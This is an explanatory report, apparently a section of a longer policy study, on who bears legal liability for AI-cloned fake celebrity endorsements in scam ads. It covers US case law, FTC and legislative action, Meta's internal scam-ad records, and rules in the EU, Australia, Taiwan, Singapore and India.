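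The Court unanimously rejected the claim, holding that aiding and abetting requires "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing", according to LexBlog. The relatives complained mostly about the companies' failure to act but had not identified a duty to act. *Taamneh* interpreted a federal statute, but the Court drew on common-law principles that state judges also use. The decision would greatly help a developer that cloned a voice for one unknown customer among many.

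The Supreme Court's March 25, 2026 copyright decision in *Cox v. Sony* would give developers even more protection if judges extended it. Over two years, the internet provider Cox received at least 163,148 notices of infringement and cut off only 32 subscribers for it, according to Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion. The Court held 9–0 that Cox was not liable for contributing to its users' infringement, according to SCOTUSblog's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* page.

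Under Justice Clarence Thomas's opinion, a service provider is liable only if it intended customers to infringe. According to the law firm Sterne Kessler, a copyright owner can prove that intent by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or tailored its service to it. Continuing to serve known infringers is not enough. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but objected that the opinion "unnecessarily limits secondary liability". The Congressional Research Service expects the ruling to make it harder to hold AI companies liable for their users' copyright infringement (*Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers*).

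If courts applied *Cox* to fake endorsements, the cloning developer could ignore the actor's complaint without becoming liable, provided it had not encouraged impersonation and its tool had substantial lawful uses. But the analogy is imperfect because a cloning service generates the fake voice itself, whereas Cox only carried its customers' data. Closing one seller's account also harms nobody else, whereas cutting off an internet connection can take a whole household offline.

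Trademark law has its own rule, which *Cox* did not overturn. In *Inwood v. Ives* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a manufacturer shares liability if it keeps supplying someone it knows, or has reason to know, is infringing a trademark. The Ninth Circuit applies this rule to service providers that directly control and monitor what the infringer uses. A developer that runs the cloning software on its own servers may meet that condition. The actor's strongest federal argument would therefore be that the developer contributed to a false endorsement by leaving the seller's account open after a complaint.

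### The FTC's case against Rytr

Under the FTC's "means and instrumentalities" theory, a company violates section 5 of the FTC Act by giving others the means to mislead the public. In September 2024 the agency used this theory against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could draft customer reviews. Rytr settled, and that December the FTC banned it from offering any service for generating reviews or testimonials.

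The FTC vacated the order a year later. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* reported the decision on December 22, 2025. According to Inside Privacy, it was the agency's first action under President Trump's AI Action Plan, which called for a review of orders that unduly burden AI innovation.

However, the agency kept the theory. In its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the FTC accepted that a supplier may be liable in at least three situations:

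- It gives sellers deceptive marketing material.
- Its product or service is inherently deceptive.
- It knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the product to break section 5.

The FTC found that Rytr's case fitted none of these. The tool had legitimate uses, such as writing a first draft for a customer to edit. Some users had generated thousands of reviews, but the original complaint did not allege that anyone had published a false one. Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman, argued in a 2024 dissent that the case against Rytr would apply equally to companies that make pencils, printers and televisions.

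Unlike *Rytr*, the joint-pill case involves a fraudulent ad that reached the public. If the actor sent the ad to the developer and the developer kept serving the seller, the FTC could argue that the developer had reason to know what the seller would do next. An FTC case seems unlikely while the agency's leadership is trying to reduce burdens on AI companies, but future leaders could use the same legal theory.

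The table compares what each rule requires and how it would apply to a cloning developer that ignored the actor's complaint.

| Rule | Required state of mind | Developer that ignores the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright's rule in *Cox*, if courts extended it | Intent that customers infringe, shown by encouragement or a tailored service | Probably not liable |
| Aiding and abetting, as in *Taamneh* | Conscious participation in the wrong | Possibly liable if it goes on making clips for the seller |
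| Trademark's rule in *Inwood* | Knowledge, or reason to know, that this customer is infringing | Plausibly liable for false endorsement |
| FTC's "means and instrumentalities" | Knowledge, or reason to know, that this customer will deceive | Plausibly liable, but only the FTC can sue |

### Open-weight models

These rules assume that the developer can cut off a dishonest customer. The developer of an open-weight model cannot, because it has published the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, for anyone to download. The joint-pill seller could run such a model on a private computer without opening an account or agreeing to a consent check, and could also remove many built-in safeguards.

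Microsoft disabled the public page for VibeVoice, its open speech model, in September 2025 after finding that people had used the model in ways it had not intended. Other people had already copied the files and kept them online.

A complaint from the actor would achieve little against an open-weight developer, which has no account to close and may not know who used its model. The Ninth Circuit's test for services would also favour the developer, since it no longer controls or monitors the tool. A claimant would have to challenge the decision to release the model, for example by arguing that the developer should have left out voice cloning from short samples. Courts would find that argument harder to accept than one about a tick box, because leaving out the feature would deny it to every lawful user.

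Strict product liability may not apply if the developer is a university or volunteer group that gave the model away, because the doctrine mainly covers commercial sellers. If the law put heavy duties on hosted services alone, some sellers who use fake endorsements would move to open models. Consent checks on hosted services would then be less effective, but still worth keeping, because running an open model takes more skill than using a website.

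### Bills on developer liability

A California law that took effect in January 2026, AB 316, stops defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability. The law does little to help a celebrity suing a developer, because the developer would argue that the seller who used the fake endorsement caused the harm.

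Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed a broader change in September 2025. Their AI LEAD Act would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers over unreasonable designs and inadequate warnings. Its definition of harm includes financial and reputational injury, which could remove one of the main obstacles to claims by the actor and the cheated buyers. They would still have to prove that the design caused their losses, even though the seller committed the fraud. Like the NO FAKES bill, it will lapse unless Congress passes it before its current term ends.

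The Trump administration favours the opposite approach. In March 2026 it recommended that Congress stop states from penalising AI developers for a third party's unlawful use of their models. Such a law could displace Illinois's rule on people who knowingly help a distributor, but Congress had not enacted one by early December.

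## Who can prevent the ads or pay for the harm: platform records and foreign laws

People who disagree about liability for fake endorsements often also disagree about which company could stop the ads most cheaply and who could pay when the seller has disappeared. Loss statistics, internal Meta documents and the experience of other countries provide some evidence on these questions, but most of it concerns scam ads in general, and much of it comes from companies or governments with an interest in the answer.

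### Reported losses

No US agency publishes a figure for money lost to fake celebrity endorsements. The closest one is in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which counts complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. Complaints that mentioned AI accounted for $893 million in losses, about 4 percent of the $20.9 billion total. Investment scams made up $632 million of the AI-related losses.

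The AI category also includes chatbot-written emails, faked job interviews and cloned voices of relatives in distress, but it leaves out victims who never realised that a video was fake. Losses from fake celebrities could therefore be well below or well above $893 million. Fake cures probably account for little of the recorded sum. A buyer of useless pills might file a complaint under non-payment or non-delivery, and AI-related losses of that type came to only $3.7 million.

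Press coverage sometimes mixes up these categories. The FBI's total for all internet crime losses among people over 60 is $7.7 billion, of which $352 million was AI-related. Da Costa cites the $7.7 billion figure in an article about the fake Mark Cuban ads.

The FTC's *Reported losses to scams on social media eight times higher* (2026) put losses from scams that began on social media at $2.1 billion in 2025. More than 40 percent of the people who lost money to these scams had ordered something they saw in an ad, but investment scams took more than half the money. Facebook accounted for $794 million, WhatsApp for $425 million and Instagram for $234 million, according to PPC Land's *Social media scams cost Americans $2.1B in 2025, FTC finds*. About 69 percent of the losses therefore began on Meta's platforms. The total includes romance scams and messages from hacked accounts, so it does not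 measure the harm from ads alone.

Both agencies miss most victims. The FTC cites research in which only 4.8 percent of mass-market fraud victims complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. The FTC also collected no reports during the 2025 government shutdown.

### Meta's internal estimates

The most detailed evidence about what a platform knew comes from internal Meta documents that Reuters obtained. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints the news agency's 2025 reports on them. In late 2024 Meta projected that ads for scams, illegal casinos, banned medical products and other banned goods would bring in about 10 percent of that year's revenue, or $16 billion. A narrower estimate by Meta's staff counted only ads with clear signs of fraud. They estimated that users saw 15 billion of these ads a day, and that the ads earned the company about $7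 billion a year.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called the 10 percent estimate "rough and overly-inclusive". He said that it included many legitimate ads and that the true figure was lower, but he declined to give one. He also said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58 percent in 18 months, which could mean that there were fewer scams or that users had stopped reporting them. In 2023 Meta's staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96 percent of valid reports about scam messages.

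According to the documents, Meta banned an advertiser only when its software put the likelihood of fraud at 95 percent or higher. If the software accurately rated 100 advertisers as 90 percent likely to be frauds, Meta would let all 100 keep advertising, including about 90 frauds, to avoid banning about 10 honest companies. Meta charged these suspected frauds more in its ad auctions. Stone said the higher prices were meant to make them less competitive, and that tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue. Meta could also pause a suspicious celebrity endorsement until the advertiser provided the celebrity's written consent.

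Reuters also found that in the first half of 2025, the enforcement team's actions against suspicious advertisers were not to cost Meta more than 0.15 percent of its total revenue, or about $135 million. Stone said the number came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. According to a 2024 document, Meta took in $3.5 billion every six months from the scam ads with the greatest legal risk, including ads that falsely claimed to represent a public figure.

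Santa Clara County and other US plaintiffs rely on these records, but no trial has tested them. They are also selective, as Stone complained, because Reuters saw only the documents its sources provided.

### Advertiser verification

Many regulators want platforms to check every advertiser's identity before running its ads. Google began doing so in 2020 and says it has verified more than 90 percent of its advertisers. Meta's staff estimated that checking everyone would cost about $2 billion, and that blocking advertisers who failed to verify could cost up to 4.8 percent of revenue. They thought Meta could introduce the checks in any country within six weeks, but it had not done so voluntarily when Reuters published its report in December 2025. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said that 70 percent of revenue already came from verified advertisers and that verification was "not a silver bullet".

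Meta's own tests suggest that verifying advertisers reduces scam ads but doesn't eliminate them. In the places that required universal verification, scam ads immediately fell by as much as 29 percent. In Taiwan, unverified advertisers had produced twice as much problematic advertising as verified ones, so verified advertisers still produced a good deal. Some scammers rent accounts that have already passed a check, and others submit AI-generated identity documents.

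Part of the local improvement came from shifting harm to other countries. An advertiser often gives Meta one budget to spend across several countries. If the advertiser cannot show ads in Taiwan without verification, Meta's software spends the money in the other countries. An internal document from March 2025 recorded this shift in revenue and added, "This would go for harm as well." A 29 percent fall in one country could therefore leave the worldwide number of scam ads almost unchanged.

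A crackdown on Chinese advertisers is better evidence that Meta could reduce scams overall, because those advertisers target users around the world. In the second half of 2024, a special team cut scams, gambling and other banned ads from 19 to 9 percent of Meta's China revenue. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back up to about 16 percent. Stone said the team was always temporary and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had not ordered its closure. The rebound suggests enforcement had caused much of the fall, but the figures don't show how many advertisers had moved to other platforms or to accounts outside China in the meantime.

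Outsiders find such changes hard to check. When Japanese officials began searching Meta's public ad library for scams, Meta's staff ran the same searches and deleted the suspicious ads they found. Within months, the searches returned almost none. Stone said this was not misleading because Meta removed the ads from its platforms as well as from the library. But the staff had searched for the celebrity names that people looked up most often, so the clean results show little about ads that other searches would find, and the work probably protected film stars better than doctors.

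### Matching celebrities' faces

Face matching targets fake endorsements more directly. In October 2024 Meta began a trial with about 50,000 public figures. When its systems flagged an ad as suspicious, they compared the faces in it with the public figure's profile pictures. Meta blocked the ad if the faces matched and the ad was a scam. Meta later said that user reports of fake celebrity ads had fallen by 22 percent worldwide in the first half of 2025.

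The 22 percent figure is global, so ads moving from one country to another would not explain it. But it comes from the company, measures complaints rather than ads, and does not show whether scammers moved to other platforms or switched to impersonating people outside the programme.

A match also identifies the face in the ad without showing whether the person agreed to appear. The check misses audio-only ads and fakes of people who have not enrolled. In the EU and Britain, Meta asks public figures to opt in because privacy law restricts the use of biometric data.

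### Getting money back from scammers

Victims may be able to recover stolen money if they act quickly. An FBI team asks banks to freeze fraudulent transfers before the recipient can withdraw them. In 2025 it handled 3,900 incidents and froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion at stake, or 58 percent.

That rate is weak evidence about ordinary victims, because the team handled fewer than one complaint in 250. The frozen money equalled about 3 percent of all losses reported that year, and a freeze does not guarantee that the victim gets the money back. The process also works best for large bank transfers that someone notices at once. Someone who bought pills after seeing a fake endorsement may wait weeks before deciding that they don't work.

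US prosecutors had more success in the China Liberal share scheme, the fraud behind *Bouck v. Meta*, because an unusually large amount of the money was within reach of American courts. They won forfeiture of more than $200 million, according to American Banker. Investors say they lost more than $300 million.

Some victims lose money again while trying to recover the first loss. The FBI received more than 10,500 complaints in 2025 about fake recovery services, with estimated losses of $1.4 billion, according to ASIS International's *Cryptocurrency scams*. The fraudsters pose as lawyers or officials, and some have posed as staff of the FBI's complaint centre.

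If the scammer has disappeared, the victim can next try to recover the money from their bank. US customers who are tricked into authorising a payment usually have little right to a refund, though card payments are sometimes an exception. The viewer who lost $400 on joint pills could dispute the later charges as unauthorised, but would have more trouble disputing the original order, because the pills arrived.

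Since October 2024, Britain has gone further by requiring its banks to refund up to £85,000 to most people whom scammers trick into making a bank transfer. The payments regulator reported that banks returned 88 percent of the money lost in eligible cases during the first nine months. The sending and receiving banks share the cost, and the platform that ran the ad pays nothing. British banks object to this arrangement. Lloyds told American Banker that 68 percent of the frauds its customers report now start on Meta's platforms.

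### The European Union

Three sets of EU rules could apply to a fake endorsement. The broadest is the Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024. Under the Act, a platform can be liable for illegal material that a user posts only if it knows about the material and fails to act quickly. Anyone can make the platform aware of it by sending a sufficiently precise complaint. Under Section 230, by contrast, AOL kept its protection in *Zeran* even after repeated complaints.

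The act also requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The European Commission can fine them up to 6 percent of worldwide annual revenue, or about $12 billion for Meta based on its 2025 revenue. Fines would go to public funds rather than to victims, but users can seek compensation for losses caused by a breach of the act. The Commission asked Meta for information about scam ads in late 2025, and a spokesman told Reuters there were "doubts about compliance". By early December 2026, no fine over scam ads appears to have followed, and no published figure shows that the act has reduced them.

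Data-protection law became more demanding in 2025 through a case about an ad on a Romanian marketplace site. An unidentified person had posted the ad, which falsely claimed that a woman offered sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. Russmedia, the site's owner, removed it within an hour of her request, but other sites had already copied it. A Romanian court awarded her €7,000, an appeal court ruled for Russmedia, and a higher court asked the EU's top court for guidance.

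On December 2, 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the marketplace was responsible for the personal data in its ads (*Data protection*, 2025). Before publishing an ad, the marketplace must check whether it contains sensitive data. If it does, the marketplace must refuse the ad unless it verifies that the advertiser is the person described or has that person's explicit consent, or another exemption applies. The marketplace could not rely on the usual protection for companies that host other people's material.

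Lawyers disagree about how broadly *Russmedia* applies. According to an analysis on LexBlog, the facts were unusual and the ruling should be applied to other platforms with caution. Fritz and Pfleger (2025) argue that the ruling's reasoning could cover any platform that earns money by spreading users' content containing personal data. A social network that reviews and sells ads seems closer to Russmedia's position than one that hosts a free post.

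The ruling covers only sensitive data, which would produce odd results for fake endorsements. Sensitive data includes health information, and the Romanian ad qualified despite being false, so a fake ad in which an actor says pills healed a bad knee could require a consent check. The check probably wouldn't apply if the actor praised a cryptocurrency instead, because a person's face is not automatically sensitive data. Yet investment scams cost victims far more. The actor could sue for compensation, but a cheated buyer could not rely on the breach of the actor's data rights.

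New EU payment rules would shift some buyers' losses to banks and platforms. Banks would have to refund customers tricked by fraudsters posing as the bank, according to The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026). They would also be liable for some other scams if they had not taken adequate precautions, according to Ecovis' *RegRally Insights* (2026). Linklaters' *PSD3 breakthrough EU legislators agree payments regulation reforms* explains that banks could then recover refunds from online platforms that knew about the fraudulent content and did not remove it. René Repasi, the European Parliament's lead negotiator, called the platform provision a win for Parliament in its *Payment services deal*.

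A victim of a fake celebrity endorsement would not automatically get a refund, because the scammer usually does not pose as the bank. The victim would have to show that the bank's precautions were inadequate. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Payment services* (2026) reported in October that EU law already requires banks to refund unauthorised payments immediately, even when the bank accuses the customer of gross negligence. But that case concerned a thief who had stolen a customer's login details, whereas someone who believes a fake endorsement normally makes the payment personally.

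The payment rules may do more to prevent fake investment endorsements than to compensate their victims. Major platforms could carry ads for financial services only if the provider is authorised in the country concerned, according to Finextra's *European Council and Parliament reach agreement on new payment services regulation*. A platform could check this against an official register without knowing whether a celebrity had consented. The rule would not affect sellers of fake cures.

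None of these rules are in force yet. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the EU's member governments approved them by 27 votes to none on October 29, 2026. A parliamentary committee backed them on December 1, and The Portugal Brief reports that the final vote is due on December 14. The rules would apply about 21 months after publication, so probably not before the second half of 2028. Meta's staff estimated that European and British rules making the company liable for users' scam losses could cost it as much as $9.3 billion.

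### Australia

In March 2022, Australia's consumer regulator, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission, sued Meta over Facebook ads that used public figures such as the businessman Dick Smith and the television presenter David Koch to promote cryptocurrency schemes. One person had lost more than A$650,000. The regulator alleges that Meta itself engaged in misleading conduct and knowingly took part in the advertisers' deception.

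Australia has no equivalent of Section 230, but its courts do not treat every platform as the author of its ads. In *Google v. ACCC* (2013), the country's highest court held that Google had not engaged in misleading conduct by displaying deceptive search ads, because users would understand that the claims came from the advertisers. The regulator's case against Meta therefore depends heavily on what Meta knew and did. The regulator alleges that Meta's own analysis found that 58 percent of the cryptocurrency ads it reviewed broke the company's rules or were potential scams. The case appears to have had no judgment by early December 2026, more than four years after it began.

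Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, which Parliament passed in February 2025, requires companies in designated industries to take reasonable steps to prevent, detect and disrupt scams. A platform can breach this duty without proof that it took part in a fraud. The government chose banks, telecommunications companies and certain digital platforms as the first industries. Penalties can exceed A$50 million. A victim can complain to the company, then to an outside ombudsman, and can also sue for damages. If a bank and a platform both failed in their duties, they could share the cost.

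This framework gives a cheated buyer a more direct claim against a platform than the other foreign systems described here. But a scam does not by itself prove a breach, so buyers will still have to argue about what precautions were reasonable. The framework compensates people for scam losses and does little for the celebrity.

The government planned to introduce the duties in stages from mid-2026, so their effect cannot yet be measured reliably. Reported scam losses in Australia fell by about a quarter in 2024, to A$2.03 billion, before the law passed. Closer cooperation among banks, platforms and the government may have contributed to the fall. Meta said that 102 reports from Australian banks had led it to remove about 8,000 fake celebrity ads and 9,000 scam pages.

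### Taiwan and Singapore

Taiwan relies on identity checks backed by fines. A 2023 law required platforms to verify advertisers of financial products. A platform that broke its duties under the law became liable to victims alongside the advertiser. Regulators were dissatisfied with Meta's response, so they extended verification to all advertisers the following year. They told Meta it would owe $180,000 for every unverified scam ad, according to the internal documents that Reuters reviewed. Meta complied after its staff calculated that the fines could exceed the company's entire profit in Taiwan.

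Taiwan's digital ministry says the stricter rules cut investment scam ads by 96 percent and ads impersonating people by 94 percent over the following year. These are the largest falls any of these governments has reported, and the second figure comes close to measuring fake endorsements. Both are much larger than the 29 percent Meta found in its tests, probably in part because Taiwan, besides checking identities, built an AI system to scan Meta's ads and opened a website where citizens could report scams.

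The ministry's percentages measure ads in Taiwan, not money lost, and they do not show how many of the missing ads moved to other countries or platforms. Meta's documents confirm that some moved to other countries. People in Taiwan still saw fewer of these ads, and the threat of fines seems to have mattered more than the fines themselves, since Taiwan had collected or imposed only about $590,000, for four violations in 2025.

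Singapore also requires advertiser verification. In September 2025 its police ordered Meta to introduce stronger measures, including facial recognition, against scams that impersonated senior officials. Meta faced a fine of up to S$1 million if it failed to comply without a reasonable excuse. The home affairs ministry later told Reuters that it would broaden such measures to prevent the impersonation of public figures. No one appears to have published a figure for the effect of these measures alone on fake endorsements.

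Victims in Singapore have no matching right to compensation from platforms. A separate scheme makes banks and telecommunications companies pay for certain phishing losses if they neglect specified duties, but it does not cover social networks or payments the victim chose to make.

### India

Indian law protects celebrities more than buyers. India has no right-of-publicity statute, so judges protect what they call personality rights by combining privacy law, trademark law and the rule against passing off one person's goods as another's. In 2023 the Delhi High Court barred named and unknown defendants from exploiting the actor Anil Kapoor's name, voice and image, including through AI. Aishwarya Rai Bachchan and several other film stars won similar orders in 2025.

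Some of the orders concern fake endorsements directly, and they are not limited to entertainers. The heart surgeon Devi Shetty won one in 2024 over videos that misused his identity. In May 2025 the court ordered Meta to remove deepfakes of the finance influencer Ankur Warikoo that drew people into WhatsApp groups offering share tips.

These orders are quick because judges often grant them at the first hearing, before anyone has identified the person behind the fake. The platform mainly has to remove specified material and hand over account details. It generally keeps its protection from liability unless it disobeys a court or government order. Rules that took effect in February 2026 cut the deadline for obeying such orders from 36 hours to three.

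A three-hour deadline starts only after someone has found the ad and obtained an order, and by then many buyers may have paid. Celebrities also have to pay for the lawsuit, and the Delhi court has told some of them to complain to the platform first. The orders rarely lead to compensation, because most are temporary and the sellers seldom appear in court. No published data show whether the orders have reduced the number of fake ads.

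### The supplement ad abroad

Suppose the fake ad for joint pills ran in each of these places. The seller has vanished, and nobody complained while the ad was running. The table shows whether the platform might have to pay. It treats the EU's payment rules and Australia's framework as fully in force.

| Law | Would the platform pay? | Who would receive the money? | Measured fall in scam ads |
|---|---|---|---|
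| EU, Digital Services Act | Probably not for one unreported ad, but it could owe a fine for wider failures | The public purse | None published |
| EU, *Russmedia* | Possibly, because the ad mentions the actor's knee | The actor | None published |
| EU, payment rules | No, because nobody had told it about the ad | A bank that had refunded the buyer | Too early |
| Australia, Scams Prevention Framework | Yes, if it had not taken reasonable steps | The buyer, with any penalty going to the government | Too early |
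| Taiwan | Yes, if it had not verified the seller | Mainly the government | 94 to 96 percent locally, with some displacement |
| Singapore | Only if it had broken a verification rule or an official order | The government | Up to 29 percent in Meta's tests, with some displacement |
| India | No, unless it disobeyed an order | Usually nobody | None published |

A complaint from the actor would matter most in the EU. The platform would lose its protection under the Digital Services Act if it left the ad up after the complaint, and the complaint could also make it liable under the payment rules to repay banks for later victims. In India the actor would normally need a court order in addition to complaining. In Taiwan the platform would have had to check the seller's identity before anyone complained, so the actor and the buyers would at least know whom to sue.
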